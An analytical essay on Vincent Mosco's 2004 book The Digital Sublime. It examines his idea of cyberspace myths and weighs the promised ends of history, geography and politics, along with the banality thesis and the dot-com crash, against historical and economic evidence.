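# Vincent Mosco's "The Digital Sublime": the myths of cyberspace and the dot-com boom

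## The book, its author and what it means by myth

*The Digital Sublime* (2004), subtitled "Myth, Power, and Cyberspace", is a book by the sociologist Vincent Mosco (1948–2024) about the stories people told about the internet in the 1990s. "Cyberspace" was that decade's word for the internet imagined as a separate place with its own rules. Writers, politicians and executives promised that the internet would open an age unlike any before it (the end of history), make distance unimportant (the end of geography), and break up concentrated power until government had little left to do (the end of politics). Meanwhile, investors bid up the shares of internet and telecommunications companies until the market began to fall in March 2000. Mosco calls the three promises myths, and how readers judge the book depends a good deal on what he means by that word.

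### Mosco and the origins of the book

Mosco grew up in a tenement on Mulberry Street in Manhattan's Little Italy, according to the family obituary that Carleton University published. He studied history at Georgetown University and earned a doctorate in sociology at Harvard in 1975. His supervisor was Daniel Bell, whose *The Coming of Post-Industrial Society* (1973) forecast an economy built more on knowledge and services than on manufacturing. Mosco spent a year in the Carter White House's telecommunications policy office and taught for some years in the United States. He moved to Canada in 1984, disturbed by America's turn to the right under Ronald Reagan, and spent most of the rest of his career at Carleton and at Queen's University in Ontario. His field was the political economy of communication, the study of who owns, controls and profits from media and networks.

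The first sentence of the book, reproduced on Open Library's page on *The Digital Sublime* (2020), dates Mosco's interest in the subject to the summer of 1973, when he researched trends in communication and information technology for Bell. By 1982 he had turned against his teacher's ideas. In *Pushbutton Fantasies* he examined videotex, an early system that carried text and data over telephone lines to a screen in the home. Its promoters said that people would learn, shop, bank and work without leaving the living room. Christian Fuchs, in *Vincent Mosco's Critical-Humanist Political Economy of Communication* (2024), describes *Pushbutton Fantasies* as an attack on several ideologies, among them the "post-industrial" belief that commercial videotex would create wealth for all and many satisfying knowledge jobs. Mosco instead saw a system that helped companies measure and sell audiences.

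*The Digital Sublime* treats the internet in much the same way, and now criticises Bell too. Bernadette Wegenstein's review of the book lists him with the "cosmic thinkers" whom Mosco criticises for announcing the end of history. Mosco himself wrote in *From the myth of cyberspace to the political economy of computer communication* (2005) that the vision of a post-industrial society had "broadened", in the 1980s and 90s, into the myths of the three endings.

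Mosco began to think seriously about the book in 1996 and started work in earnest in 1999, so he planned it during the boom and finished it after the crash. Much of the argument appears in his conference paper of late 2002, *From Here to Banality*. In *Critical Communication* (2025), the memoir he completed just before his death, the chapter "Rethinking Political Economy" comes before "Building a Bridge to the Digital Sublime". He wanted the bridge to connect the economic study of media, his own field, to the study of culture.

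*The Digital Sublime* has six chapters. "The Secret of Life" introduces the subject, and "Myth and Cyberspace" sets out the theory. The third chapter is about the myth of the end of history, and the fourth is about the myths of the end of distance and of politics. The fifth, "When Old Myths Were New", goes back to the telegraph, electricity, the telephone, radio and television. The last and longest, "From Ground Zero to Cyberspace and Back Again", is about the World Trade Center.

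### Myth

In his 2002 paper, Mosco treats myths "not just as false statements but as living transcendent stories" that help people cope with the contradictions of their lives. This goes beyond the everyday meaning of a myth as a widespread false belief. He assembled the definition from three older writers, who do not fully agree with one another.

Mosco takes the political part of his idea of myth from the French critic Roland Barthes. For Barthes, a myth takes something that people made, in particular circumstances and for particular reasons, and presents it as natural. His best-known example is a magazine cover on which a young Black soldier salutes the French flag. The viewer sees loyalty but not the history of conquest that put the soldier in that uniform. Barthes called this "depoliticized speech". In a passage that Wegenstein quotes, Mosco explains that myths "purify social relations"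 by removing the tensions and conflicts that make up a community's political life.

The anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss argued that people use myths to handle contradictions they cannot resolve in practice. A story can combine conflicting wishes, such as the wish for a close community and the wish to be free of any particular place. On this view, a myth is useful to the people who tell it, whereas for Barthes it mostly serves whoever benefits from things as they are.

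Reviewers remember a line from the moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre that myths "are neither true nor false, but living or dead". IFTF's *The Digital Sublime*, a review on the blog of the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation, quotes it from Mosco's second chapter. A myth is alive while people use it to make sense of what they are doing, and it dies when they stop, so refuting it is not enough to kill it. Mosco thought he could see a myth surviving in this way in late 2002. After what he called arguably the greatest collapse in modern business history, the December issue of the technology magazine *Wired* ran a cover story on technology and religion, with a feature titled "God is the Machine".

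An example from the 2002 paper shows how the parts work together. In 1995 Nicholas Negroponte, founding director of MIT's Media Lab, published a column in *Wired* in the form of a letter to Newt Gingrich, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives. The letter's declared purpose was to get the Library of Congress digitised. Negroponte opened with the move "from a world of atoms to one of bits", then asked both parties to work together, not least so that the United States could "help (read: force) other nations" to deregulate and privatise their telecommunications. Mosco reads the letter as a prayer followed by a quest, in which the futurists Alvin and Heidi Toffler appear as fellow prophets, and regulation and public control stand between the hero and the promised land like a two-headed monster. This illustrates Barthes's point, because the letter turns the sale of telephone companies,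 a contested policy with winners and losers, into a stage in a journey that everyone is making anyway. Mosco also notices that it is odd to force countries to accept a technology of freedom, but he does not think this weakens the story. "Myth does not know irony," he writes, and believers treat a contradiction as a distraction from the mission.

### The sublime

Mosco uses myth to explain what people believed about cyberspace, and the sublime to explain why the belief was exciting. Edmund Burke, in his *Philosophical Enquiry* of the 1750s, used "sublime" for the mixture of terror and delight that people feel before something vast, obscure or overwhelmingly powerful that does not actually threaten them. The feeling depends on strangeness, and Burke contrasted it with the "stale, unaffecting familiarity" of ordinary things. Mosco drew on this contrast for the opposite of the sublime, which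 he calls the banal.

In 1790, Immanuel Kant moved the sublime from the object into the mind. In his account, the imagination cannot take in a storm or a mountain range. The observer then discovers that reason can think of what the senses cannot grasp, such as the infinite, and so feels raised above nature.

Two historians of American technology applied the idea to machines. Leo Marx, in *The Machine in the Garden* (1964), described a "rhetoric of the technological sublime", nineteenth-century hymns to progress that rose "like froth on a tide of exuberant self-regard" over every misgiving. David Nye later argued, in a passage that Fuchs reproduces, that when the overwhelming object is a railroad or a dam, it is itself a product of human reason. Kant's observer was overpowered by nature and recovered by thinking, whereas a crowd in front of a great bridge admires human power directly. Hardly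 anyone in that crowd helped build the bridge, and Nye adds that the exaltation came with "fears of individual powerlessness and insignificance".

The digital sublime is Mosco's name for the same awe when people feel it about computers and networks. Unlike Nye's cases, such as a dam, cyberspace is not something people can stand in front of, so the awe has to come largely from what they write and say about it. This may be one reason Mosco spends so much of the book on other people's books.

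### Seeing with both eyes

Mosco intended his study of awe and storytelling to cover money too. According to the publisher's synopsis of *The Digital Sublime*, cyberspace has to be seen "with both eyes", culturally and materially.

In his 2005 article, Mosco describes cyberspace as the joint product of digitisation and commodification. Digitisation turns words, pictures and sound into one common code, which networks can carry cheaply in small addressed packets. Commodification turns things that people value for their use into things that companies can sell. Each process drives the other. A broadcaster in the age of analogue television could sell advertisers only a mass audience at a price per thousand viewers. A company with a digital network can record each transaction, so it can offer advertisers a much narrower audience, such as women of 18 to 25 who order pop concerts on pay-per-view.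 That gives the company a reason to digitise more. Mosco calls this "far more banal than the end of history" and adds that "there is considerable power in this banality".

The two views are supposed to correct each other. An economist who looks only at the sale of audiences cannot explain why so many people found the internet thrilling, and a student of culture who looks only at the thrill will miss who profited. Sean Cubitt (2004), reviewing *The Digital Sublime*, considered this synthesis central to the book. He thought the myths it describes, though absurd, lasted because they satisfied "other cravings than rational ones".

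### A strain in the definition

Mosco ends the 2002 paper with *The Wizard of Oz*, in which a small dog pulls back the curtain and exposes the great wizard as an ordinary man working a special-effects machine. He says it is "child's play" to "debunk the myth, finger the conjurer", but it is harder to explain why people wanted a wizard.

Yet Mosco does a good deal of debunking himself. He defines myths as "seductive tales containing promises unfulfilled or even unfulfillable", and writes that they "fall short of reality", which only a statement that can be false can do. Fuchs, who edited a journal issue and two books with Mosco and shared his Marxist interests, bases his reading of *The Digital Sublime* as a critique of ideology on these passages. In this reading, the myths are fictitious and untrue, and Mosco debunks them by pointing to corporate monopoly, surveillance and warfare. Fuchs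 even defines the digital sublime as the claim that digital technologies are new wonders that necessarily bring drastic change, which mostly leaves out the feeling of awe.

Mosco's later work does not fully fit Fuchs's firm reading. In *The Two Marxes* (2014), an encyclopedia chapter, Mosco contrasts Karl Marx, whose followers treated technology as banal and looked for domination and struggle behind it, with Leo Marx, who saw the sublime as "a genuine experience of meaningful transcendence" and not false consciousness. Mosco wanted to bring the two approaches together, while Fuchs's account concentrates on Karl Marx's.

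Another objection is that the myths may not be stories at all. *Mosco and Myth* (2021), a blog post by an admirer of the book, calls the old prediction that the telegraph would bring world peace "myth as false belief, not myth as socially significant story". The post is mainly about Mosco's later *Becoming Digital* (2017), but the example appears in both books. The prediction has no obvious characters or plot. The Negroponte letter partly answers the objection, since it has prophets, an obstacle and a destination. But Mosco supplied the monster and the hero himself, and many of his other examples are plain forecasts.

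The strain matters because it affects what could count against the book. If myths really are neither true nor false, Mosco could tell a futurist who proved that distance had died that truth was never the issue. By the same rule he could take no credit if distance turned out to be alive and well. Nothing that happened after 2004 would bear on the argument either way. In practice he did not keep to MacIntyre's line, and his case rests on at least four claims about the world that a reader can check:

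- The three endings did not come. Mosco writes that the internet is "a deeply political place", and he thinks the same of the world around it. The record of what happened to distance, governments and conflict bears on this directly.
- Earlier technologies drew the same promises. People said of the telegraph, electricity, the telephone, radio and television what they later said of cyberspace, and then forgot that they had said it. Historians can check the quotations, and can also ask how typical they were.
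- Technologies matter most once they are banal. Mosco holds that they become important forces for social and economic change after people stop marvelling at them, as electricity did when it "withdrew into the woodwork". Testing this means dating both the end of the wonder and the growth of the effects. For computers that disappear into everyday objects, Mosco himself expected no answer for "50 years or so", in a passage that IFTF quotes with some impatience.
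- Myth helped keep investors buying. In 2002 Mosco wrote that myths "propelled a mania in stock markets", and the publisher's synopsis credits him with the stronger view that belief in a new world kept people bidding up shares even after the crash had begun. This is a claim about causes, so it needs evidence of why investors bought, beyond the fact that the stories and the high prices appeared together.

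## The promised ends of history, geography and politics

Mosco's 2002 paper lists more than a hundred books that announced the end of something, all published between 1998 and October 2002 and received by Harvard University's library. Their subjects included the end of agriculture, baseball, homework, masculinity, patience and the Microsoft era. Six announced the end of time, and eight the end of the world. Mosco attributed this partly to the millennium, but he also saw "a general willingness to entertain the prospect of a fundamental turning point".

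The list is weak evidence about the internet. Mosco gives no figure for any earlier period, so a reader cannot tell whether claims of endings had become more common. The Cold War had ended, and a book about the end of torture or sweatshops may be a demand more than a forecast. History appears four times, politics once and geography not at all. Mosco's case for the three myths therefore depends on a few authors and on whether he answers what they wrote.

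### The end of history

Francis Fukuyama, then an official in the US State Department, published the essay "The End of History?" in 1989 and expanded it into a book in 1992. He suggested that the world might have reached "the end point of mankind's ideological evolution". Fascism and communism had failed, and he saw no other system with a credible claim to replace liberal democracy everywhere. In the book, he gave two reasons to expect countries to converge on it. Modern science gives states that adopt similar economies an advantage over those that refuse, and people want others to recognise them as equals, which only liberal democracy offers to everyone. In the essay, Fukuyama called the liberal victory "as yet incomplete in the real or material world" and still expected terrorism and wars of national liberation to continue.

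Other writers promised a much stranger ending. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit palaeontologist who died in 1955, imagined a layer of thought, the noosphere, forming around the planet as human minds became more closely linked. He believed the pressure of this linked intelligence would eventually produce an evolutionary leap. In a passage Wegenstein quotes from the book, Mosco explains that the noosphere finally "destroys the material substrate and frees itself to expand in pure thought". Teilhard's admirers in the 1990s thought he had foreseen the internet.

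Negroponte's *Being Digital* (1995) was more practical. It called the change from atoms to bits "irrevocable and unstoppable", and argued that industries that shipped information on paper, tape or plastic would have to send it down a wire. The inventor Ray Kurzweil went further in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He argued that people die because their minds depend on the "longevity of our hardware", meaning the body. Once they could move their minds into computers, they would back themselves up like other files. He forecast that in 2099 life expectancy would no longer be "a viable term in relation to intelligent beings".

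Mosco answers all four with the history of earlier inventions and with current events. Near the end of the book he cites the attacks of 11 September 2001, the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, and the anti-globalisation movement, which had organised partly through the internet. He concludes that "time, space and power have returned with a vengeance".

This argument misses Fukuyama's main claim. In his 1989 essay he expected events such as terrorist attacks, and in October 2001 he argued that radical Islamism had little appeal outside the Muslim world and so was no universal rival to liberalism. Mosco's summary also gives technology a larger part than Fukuyama did at first. Mosco puts "new media and liberal democracy" together at the end of human development, whereas the essay's main remark on media is a joke that the final form of society is liberal democracy with "easy access to VCRs and stereos".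 Fukuyama later wrote about the internet, and the literary scholar Chris McGahan, in *Whither the Actually Existing Internet?* (2005), thinks Mosco shows effectively that Fukuyama applied his old thesis to it in "boilerplate fashion" and brushed aside the gap between people with and without access.

The spread of democracy is a fairer test, and Fukuyama does badly on it. The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, which asks several thousand experts to rate political systems, counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies in its *Democracy Report 2025*, the first autocratic majority in more than twenty years. Autocracies governed 72 percent of the world's population, the highest share since 1978. Fukuyama could reply that 56 of the 91 still hold multiparty elections, which suggests that their rulers have found no better way to justify their power than to imitate democracy. That defence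 works less well for China, whose government presents its one-party system as a success in its own right. The figures are strong evidence against the expectation that countries would converge, though they do not settle whether a rival idea has appeared.

Negroponte's predictions were better than Mosco's account suggests. Mosco describes him as a prophet bidding farewell to "the world of atoms, with its coarse, confining, materiality", and Cubitt adds that even Amazon needs FedEx to deliver its parcels. But *Being Digital* already concedes that sweaters and Chinese food will not turn into bits for a very long time, and that their sellers will have to rely on FedEx, bicycles and sneakers until then. For goods that consist of information, the forecast was good. Streaming brought in 69 percent of the recording industry's worldwide revenue in 2024, according to its trade body, IFPI. Mosco's criticism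 of Negroponte's word "unstoppable" is stronger, because the word presents the decisions of companies and governments as natural events.

Unlike Teilhard's noosphere, Kurzweil's forecast can be checked, though most of it is not yet due. No one has moved a human mind into a computer. His prediction that computers would routinely pass for human in conversation by 2029 looks much stronger. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges held five-minute text conversations with a person and a program at the same time, and picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time. This result doesn't affect Mosco's objection to Kurzweil, which was to the idea of escaping death and history.

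### The end of geography

Frances Cairncross, a journalist at *The Economist*, gave the second myth its best-known name in *The Death of Distance* (1997). She argued, more modestly than the title suggests, that distance would stop determining the cost of communication, and that this would change where people work and where companies put any job done at a screen. She also made bolder predictions, including world peace, because she expected people who talk to and trade with one another to understand one another better.

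Kenichi Ohmae, a management consultant, had made a similar argument about business in *The Borderless World* (1990). He wrote that the boundaries between countries were as clear as ever on a political map, but had "largely disappeared" on a map of financial and industrial activity. In *The End of the Nation State* (1995), he predicted that regions, such as Hong Kong and the neighbouring part of southern China, would replace nations as the natural units of the economy. Even if this forecast about nations were right, geography would still matter.

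Mosco compresses these arguments considerably. The 2002 paper presents Cairncross as saying that cyberspace lets people feel what it is like to be anywhere at any time they choose, and Ohmae as saying that any attempt to create boundaries is "doomed to failure". Mosco answers that the network itself grew out of particular places. In the 2005 article, he names California's Silicon Valley and New York's Silicon Alley as the "magic places" where the awe took root. He adds that the belief in a world without atoms had physical effects, because it encouraged planners to remake whole districts and to regard "destruction and dislocation" as a small sacrifice. The book's long chapter on the World Trade Center examines one such case.

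Reviewers disagree about how Mosco treats William Mitchell, an MIT architect who wrote two books about cities and networks. Wegenstein says that Mosco uses the books as "important counter-readings" to Cairncross's optimism, while IFTF lists Mitchell among the makers of the myth. The 2002 paper supports IFTF's reading. It presents Mitchell directly after Cairncross and Ohmae, as a believer in "near boundless choices" about where to live and work, and quotes his claim in *City of Bits* (1995) that the Net is "fundamentally and profoundly antispatial". Wegenstein is describing the book, however, and Mosco may have softened this view of Mitchell there.

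Both readings can be traced to Mitchell's own writing. In the same passage of *City of Bits*, Mitchell writes that "you log in from wherever you physically happen to be", which keeps the user's body in one place. In *e-topia* (1999), Mitchell first declares that the traditional city is "finally flatlining" and that bits have "done it in", but a few lines later welcomes "the new, network-mediated metropolis". Mitchell also jokes about the fashion for endings, naming the death of God, of the author and of the drive-in. Mosco uses the antispatial quotation to show that cyberspace puts "an end to geography as we know it". He reads the sentence correctly but is unfair to Mitchell, who expected cities to change and went on designing for them.

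Economists have for decades estimated how distance affects trade between pairs of countries, after allowing for the size of their economies. In *The Puzzling Persistence of the Distance Effect on Bilateral Trade* (2008), Anne-Célia Disdier and Keith Head pooled 1,467 such estimates from 103 papers. On average, a 10 percent increase in distance went with about 9 percent less trade. The effect grew around the middle of the twentieth century and then stayed high, even as telephone calls and data became cheap.

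Most of that trade is in goods that have to be shipped, so it is a harsh test of a claim about communication. Bernardo Blum and Avi Goldfarb (2006) avoided the shipping problem by studying which foreign websites Americans visited. Even after they accounted for language and immigration, visits fell with distance for music, games and pornography, where taste matters. Distance had no measurable effect on visits for software and other products that depend little on taste. Cairncross's reasoning fits software but not music, since people still preferred music from nearby when distance added nothing to its cost.

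A later study gives Cairncross more support. Andreas Lendle and colleagues (2016) compared trade on eBay with ordinary trade between the same countries in similar goods, and found the effect of distance 65 percent smaller on eBay. They think the site makes it easier to find foreign sellers and judge whether they are honest. On this explanation, distance hinders ordinary trade partly through ignorance and mistrust, which a network can reduce.

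The pandemic moved work further in the direction Cairncross predicted than Mosco allowed for. Surveys by José María Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis show that Americans did about 7 percent of paid full workdays at home in 2019 and a little over a quarter in 2025. People who split the week between home and an office still have to live within reach of the office, and many others, from nurses to builders, cannot do their jobs from home at all. Still, the change is large, and it has come in jobs done at a screen, as Cairncross described. Of the consequences Cairncross's book promised, peace has fared worst. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted 61 armed conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, more than in any other year since its records begin in 1946.

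McGahan complains that Mosco's book offers no "counterexamples from actually existing cyberspace" and contains almost nothing about what people do online. McGahan suggests one counterexample that Mosco could have used against Ohmae. The media scholar Tara McPherson had studied websites on which white Southerners in the United States built a "virtual Confederacy" to celebrate the South and their membership of it. The network was supposed to make place irrelevant, but using it left these people more attached to their region.

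McGahan recognises that Mosco set out to study the stories and not the users. The objection still has force, because Mosco claims that the stories are wrong about the world, and that claim needs evidence about the world. McPherson's example is a single website, which cannot show what is typical either, but later data are consistent with it. Michael Bailey and colleagues (2018) mapped friendships on Facebook and found that, in the average American county, about 63 percent of users' friends within the country lived less than 100 miles away.

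### The end of politics

*Cyberspace and the American Dream* (Dyson, Gilder and colleagues, 1994) is the fullest political statement of the three myths. The Progress and Freedom Foundation, a Washington think tank close to Gingrich, published it with the subtitle "A Magna Carta for the Knowledge Age". The four main contributors were the technology analyst Esther Dyson, the writer George Gilder, Ronald Reagan's former science adviser George Keyworth and Alvin Toffler. They took their history from Toffler, who held that a First Wave of farming had given way to a Second Wave of mass industry, and that a Third Wave of knowledge was arriving.

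The argument is that factories made money by producing the same thing in great numbers, so the industrial age favoured big organisations with standard rules, and governments grew to match. Computers make variety cheap, so companies can tailor products to each customer and small firms can challenge large ones, as the makers of personal computers had just challenged IBM. Society then becomes too varied and complex for any central office to manage. Dyson and colleagues concluded that the new technology "spells the death of the central institutional paradigm of modern life", by which they meant bureaucracy, and that government would become "vastly smaller (perhaps by 50 percent or more)".

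The Magna Carta leaves more for government to do than its reputation may suggest. It states that "smaller government does not imply weak government", and expects the transition to need more government activity than at any time since the New Deal. It calls defining property rights in cyberspace perhaps the government's most urgent task in information policy. It says government should stop setting prices and deciding who may enter the telecommunications market, and should rely on antitrust law to prevent new monopolies.

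John Perry Barlow, a lyricist for the Grateful Dead and a founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, published *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* in February 1996. He addressed the world's governments as "weary giants of flesh and steel" and told them they had no moral right to rule the people who gathered online, nor "any methods of enforcement we have true reason to fear". This is the purest version of the promised end of politics, yet IFTF notes that Mosco mentions Barlow's work only in passing.

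Mosco instead targets the foundation's circle, to which he attributes a wide range of beliefs. In his account, they believe that power is moving from institutions to networks, which will overthrow both the city and the nation-state. Some look forward to a "quantum politics" as unpredictable as the behaviour of subatomic particles. They even expect the fear of war to end, because computers will run a shield against ballistic missiles. Mosco traces that hope from Reagan, who told Mikhail Gorbachev that he saw the "hand of providence" in it, to George W. Bush. Neither missile defence nor the abolition of the nation-state appears in the Magna Carta, so a reader who knew the document only from Mosco's summary would think it closer to Barlow's than it is.

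Mosco gives a better answer in the 2005 article. A network works only if everyone's equipment follows the same technical standards, and competing firms are reluctant to agree on standards because doing so means sharing valuable information. Governments have had to step in since the telegraph era, when the body now called the International Telecommunication Union began to set common rules. It gave each country one vote. When newly independent countries used their votes to seek wider access to communications, Mosco writes, the United States and other industrial powers began looking for alternatives. The technical decisions had always been political, and they remained so when they moved to another body such as ICANN, which manages internet names.

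Mosco also argues that digital networks concentrate ownership. Once print, broadcasting and telephone calls travel in the same code, one company can own all three, and he names a handful that dominated American media. This directly contradicts the Magna Carta, where Dyson and colleagues wrote that cheap knowledge "destroys economies-of-scale". Yet they also wanted regulators to let telephone companies, which owned most of the optical fibre, join forces with cable companies, which already had 57 million connections to homes. They called it "socially elitist" to make the two industries compete.

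Events since then have given each side some support. Several of Mosco's giants proved fragile. General Electric sold its television business, Time Warner passed from one owner to another, and CanWest, one of the four firms he said dominated Canadian media, sought protection from its creditors in 2009. This resembles the competition Dyson and colleagues predicted, in which new technologies bring down old leaders. Mosco also allowed for this, warning in the same article that the supposed power of media companies can itself become a myth. But the firms that replaced them are larger. In August 2024 a US federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search, where it handled about nine in ten queries. He reasoned partly that a search engine with more users collects more data and can use it to improve its results, which is an economy of scale built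 on cheap knowledge. The government brought the case under antitrust law, the tool the Magna Carta had recommended.

The forecast that government would shrink has failed so far. US federal spending was about 20 percent of national output in 1994 and about 23 percent in 2024. Dyson and colleagues set no date for the reduction, but they called it "inevitable", so Mosco is arguing here against something they plainly said. They did get their way on a smaller issue, the "clipper chip", a device that would have let the government read encrypted communications. They objected to it in the document, and the government dropped it within a few years.

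Barlow's claim about enforcement has proved the least accurate. The campaign group Access Now counted 296 deliberate internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, the most since it began counting in 2016. Myanmar and India accounted for more than half. Shutdowns are crude and hurt the local economy, and governments with finer controls have less need of them. China, for example, filters foreign websites every day and requires companies to censor their own users. Democracies also enforce rules online. Since December 2025, Australia has required the largest social media platforms to keep children under 16 from holding accounts.

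None of this bears on Barlow's moral claim that governments ought to leave the internet alone, and the history of his declaration shows why the two claims need separating. He wrote it in anger at the Communications Decency Act, which made it a crime to send "indecent" material to minors online. In 1997 the Supreme Court, part of the government whose authority he had rejected, gave him the result he wanted by striking down that provision.

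## Earlier technologies, the dot-com crash and the World Trade Center

Mosco's main reply to the futurists is that people had heard similar promises before. His fifth chapter collects the promises that inventors, executives and magazines made about five earlier technologies. He had already used many of the examples in his 2002 paper, and took them largely from historians' books.

### Five earlier revolutions

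In December 1868, guests at a New York banquet toasted Samuel Morse. The toastmaster said his telegraph had "annihilated both space and time". Another speaker Mosco quotes praised the telegraph for "promoting peace and harmony throughout the world". Less than two years after the banquet, Otto von Bismarck of Prussia shortened a telegram from Ems so that it read like an insult to France, and released it to the press. France declared war within a week. Mosco describes a quieter outcome, in which the telegraph "faded into the woodwork of routine commerce".

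Mosco's material on electricity is more about wonder than politics. A magazine at the turn of the century compared the lights of an exhibition to the wands of "colossal magicians". In the 1940s, a Tennessee farmer told a church meeting that the greatest thing on earth was to have the love of God in your heart, and the next greatest was to have electricity in your home. The farmer's awe seems understandable, since private companies had seen little profit in rural lines and many farms got power only after the Roosevelt administration began lending money for them in 1935.

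Promoters of the telephone said it would free "women slaves" from shopping trips, "save the Nation" and make writing obsolete, but people continued to write. The sociologist Claude Fischer interviewed Americans who had first seen telephones in the 1890s, and they still spoke of them with something like awe. People born a few years later told him that "telephones were no big deal". In *America Calling* (1992), Fischer concluded that callers mostly used the telephone to keep up the ties they already had.

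Mosco's most detailed example is radio. Guglielmo Marconi, its best-known inventor, called it the only force that offered any hope of permanent peace. *The New Republic* believed it had done away with "political middlemen", and another commentator expected the microphone to end the career of the "soap box spellbinder", whose gestures listeners could not see. Educators planned a "University of the Air". Then the armed forces and large companies pushed amateurs and educators off the airwaves, and advertisers moved in. By 1927 *The New Republic* was complaining that radio "turns to propaganda as easily as the aeroplane turns to bombing". Spellbinders also succeeded on radio. In the 1930s Charles Coughlin, a Michigan priest who eventually preached antisemitism, had an audience of millions.

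Lee de Forest, whose vacuum tube made broadcasting possible, eventually called radio a "stench in the nostrils of the gods of the ionosphere". In 1928 he had hoped that television would offer weekly tours of art galleries and road-safety talks by "some earnest police traffic officer". David Sarnoff, the head of the Radio Corporation of America, presented television as "a torch of hope in a troubled world" at the 1939 World's Fair in New York, which was still in its first season when Germany invaded Poland.

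Cable brought a second round of promises about television. In 1970 the journalist Ralph Lee Smith published "The Wired Nation", an article that asked the US government to pay for an "electronic highway system" as it had paid for interstate roads. Mark Surman's *Wired Words*, a paper from the mid-1990s, lists what enthusiasts thought would arrive within a few years: home shopping, banking and voting, electronic mail, films on demand and digital libraries. Mosco adds that one think tank recommended cable as a cure for urban riots. Surman quotes the media scholar Thomas Streeter, who described cable's story as one of "repeated high hopes followed by repeated disappointments". Cable remained a one-way medium, and a few large companies came to own it, although activists won community channels on which anyone could broadcast.

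Streeter's verdict now needs qualifying, because the enthusiasts were right about the services, though wrong about the date and the social effects. Voting from home is still rare, but everything else on the list is routine, and many households get it through a cable company's wire.

### The pattern, and why people forget it

Mosco sees the same sequence with each new technology. It inspires awe, and people predict that it will bring peace, democracy and better schools. They also praise the young, who seem to understand it by instinct. Smith wrote of a high-school student at a small cable station who "learned everything in three days", and Mosco compares this with the "Radio Boys" of the 1920s and the young wizards of the Web. The *Foreword* review of the book highlights this generation gap, in which older people appear mainly as complainers. Then business takes over, the wonder fades, and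 people forget the promises and later repeat them about another technology.

The whole sequence fits radio and cable well. It fits the telephone less well, because the telephone was a commercial product from the start and there was nothing for business to take over. Mosco's account of electricity describes plenty of awe but no promise of peace.

Mosco attributes this forgetting to people's wish to believe that their own era is unique. They ignore earlier generations who believed the same, which he calls an "almost willful, historical amnesia". Surman similarly suggests that people enjoy feeling that they are living through a turning point. Surman found a *New York Times Magazine* writer claiming that the term "information highway" did not exist in 1990, although Smith's article had appeared twenty years earlier.

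But one of Mosco's own sources counts against this explanation. He took several of his radio quotations from "Déjà Vu All Over Again", Todd Lappin's article in the May 1995 issue of *Wired* about how radio had disappointed people. Negroponte's letter to Gingrich, Mosco's favorite example of faith in cyberspace, appeared in the same issue, two pages after Lappin's article ended. Readers could see both, so at least some believers had not forgotten the earlier promises. They thought that this time was different. MacIntyre's idea that refuting a myth does not kill it explains this better than amnesia does.

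It is also hard to tell how typical the quotations are. Mosco concedes that Marconi and the president of General Electric stood to gain from praising radio, but answers that people with no "ax to grind", such as the Episcopal bishop of Washington, agreed with them. He doesn't count the sceptics, such as Henry David Thoreau, who remarked of the telegraph in *Walden* (1854) that "Maine and Texas, it may be, have nothing important to communicate". The parallels are a good reason to distrust anyone who says a new network will bring peace, since that forecast has failed so often, but they are a weaker guide to narrower forecasts, such as Smith's prediction of electronic mail.

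### Does a technology matter most when it is boring?

Mosco uses electricity as the model for his claim that technologies matter most once they are banal. According to David Nye, a single arc light in a shop window drew a crowd in 1880. By the 1890s it took an electric sign to attract attention, and soon those were "hardly worth a glance" either. Mosco says electricity gained its greatest strength only after it had become this ordinary.

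The economic historian Paul David had studied the same delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). He wanted to explain why American companies had bought so many computers with so little visible effect on productivity. Power stations had begun selling electricity in the early 1880s, yet in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. They did not supply half of it until about 1920, and manufacturing productivity surged in the next decade.

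In the steam-powered factories David describes, one large engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand wherever the shaft ran. At first, owners replaced the engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved them little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then build lighter, single-storey factories, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and stop one without stopping the rest. Few owners would tear down a sound factory to do this, so the change came only as the old plants wore out.

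The dates fit Mosco's argument well, since the crowds had left the shop windows long before the 1920s. But David attributes the rise in factory productivity to engineers redesigning the factories, not to people's boredom with electricity. The redesign took decades, during which people also happened to get used to electric light. Banality may be only a sign that a technology has been around for long enough.

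Other cases fit Mosco's argument less well. The first lasting telegraph cable across the Atlantic opened in 1866 and cut the time news took to travel between New York and Liverpool from about ten days to one. Claudia Steinwender found in *Real Effects of Information Frictions* (2018) that the gap between cotton prices in the two cities then narrowed by about a third and that exports rose. People were still celebrating the telegraph when this happened.

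Computers are a harder problem for the thesis. Output per hour in American business grew by about 1.5 percent a year from 1973 to 1995, and then by nearly 3 percent a year until about 2004. The economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel credited information technology with about two-thirds of the acceleration in the late 1990s, when wonder at the technology was at its height. Growth then fell back to about its old rate as the internet became ordinary. Mosco could answer that much of the gain came from stock-control systems and office databases, which had never inspired awe. That is a fair point, but it attributes the awe and much of the gain to different technologies, while the thesis was supposed to describe a single technology passing from awe to ordinary use.

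Mosco took his view of the computer's future from Mark Weiser of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, who proposed "ubiquitous computing" in 1988. Computers would spread into ordinary objects and gain power as people noticed them less. Mosco thought this was more likely than virtual reality to change society. IFTF's reviewer thought the 50 years he allowed for an answer was too long, because many well-informed people expected ubiquitous computing much sooner, and the designer Adam Greenfield already saw it "in limited release in select cities". The reviewer was right about the timing. Within twenty years, computers had disappeared into cars, thermostats and bank cards. But the smartphone, which about nine in ten American adults own, competes for their attention all day instead of going unnoticed.

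### Why investors kept buying

The Nasdaq Composite, a share index weighted heavily toward technology companies, ended 1998 at about 2,190. It peaked at 5,048.62 on 10 March 2000 and fell to 1,114.11 by 9 October 2002, a loss of 78 percent. It did not close above that peak until April 2015. The publisher's synopsis attributes the buying that continued after the crash began to belief in a new world, not to "willful ignorance of the laws of economics". Investors did keep buying. The index had fallen 37 percent by late May 2000, but by mid-July it had risen more than a third from that low.

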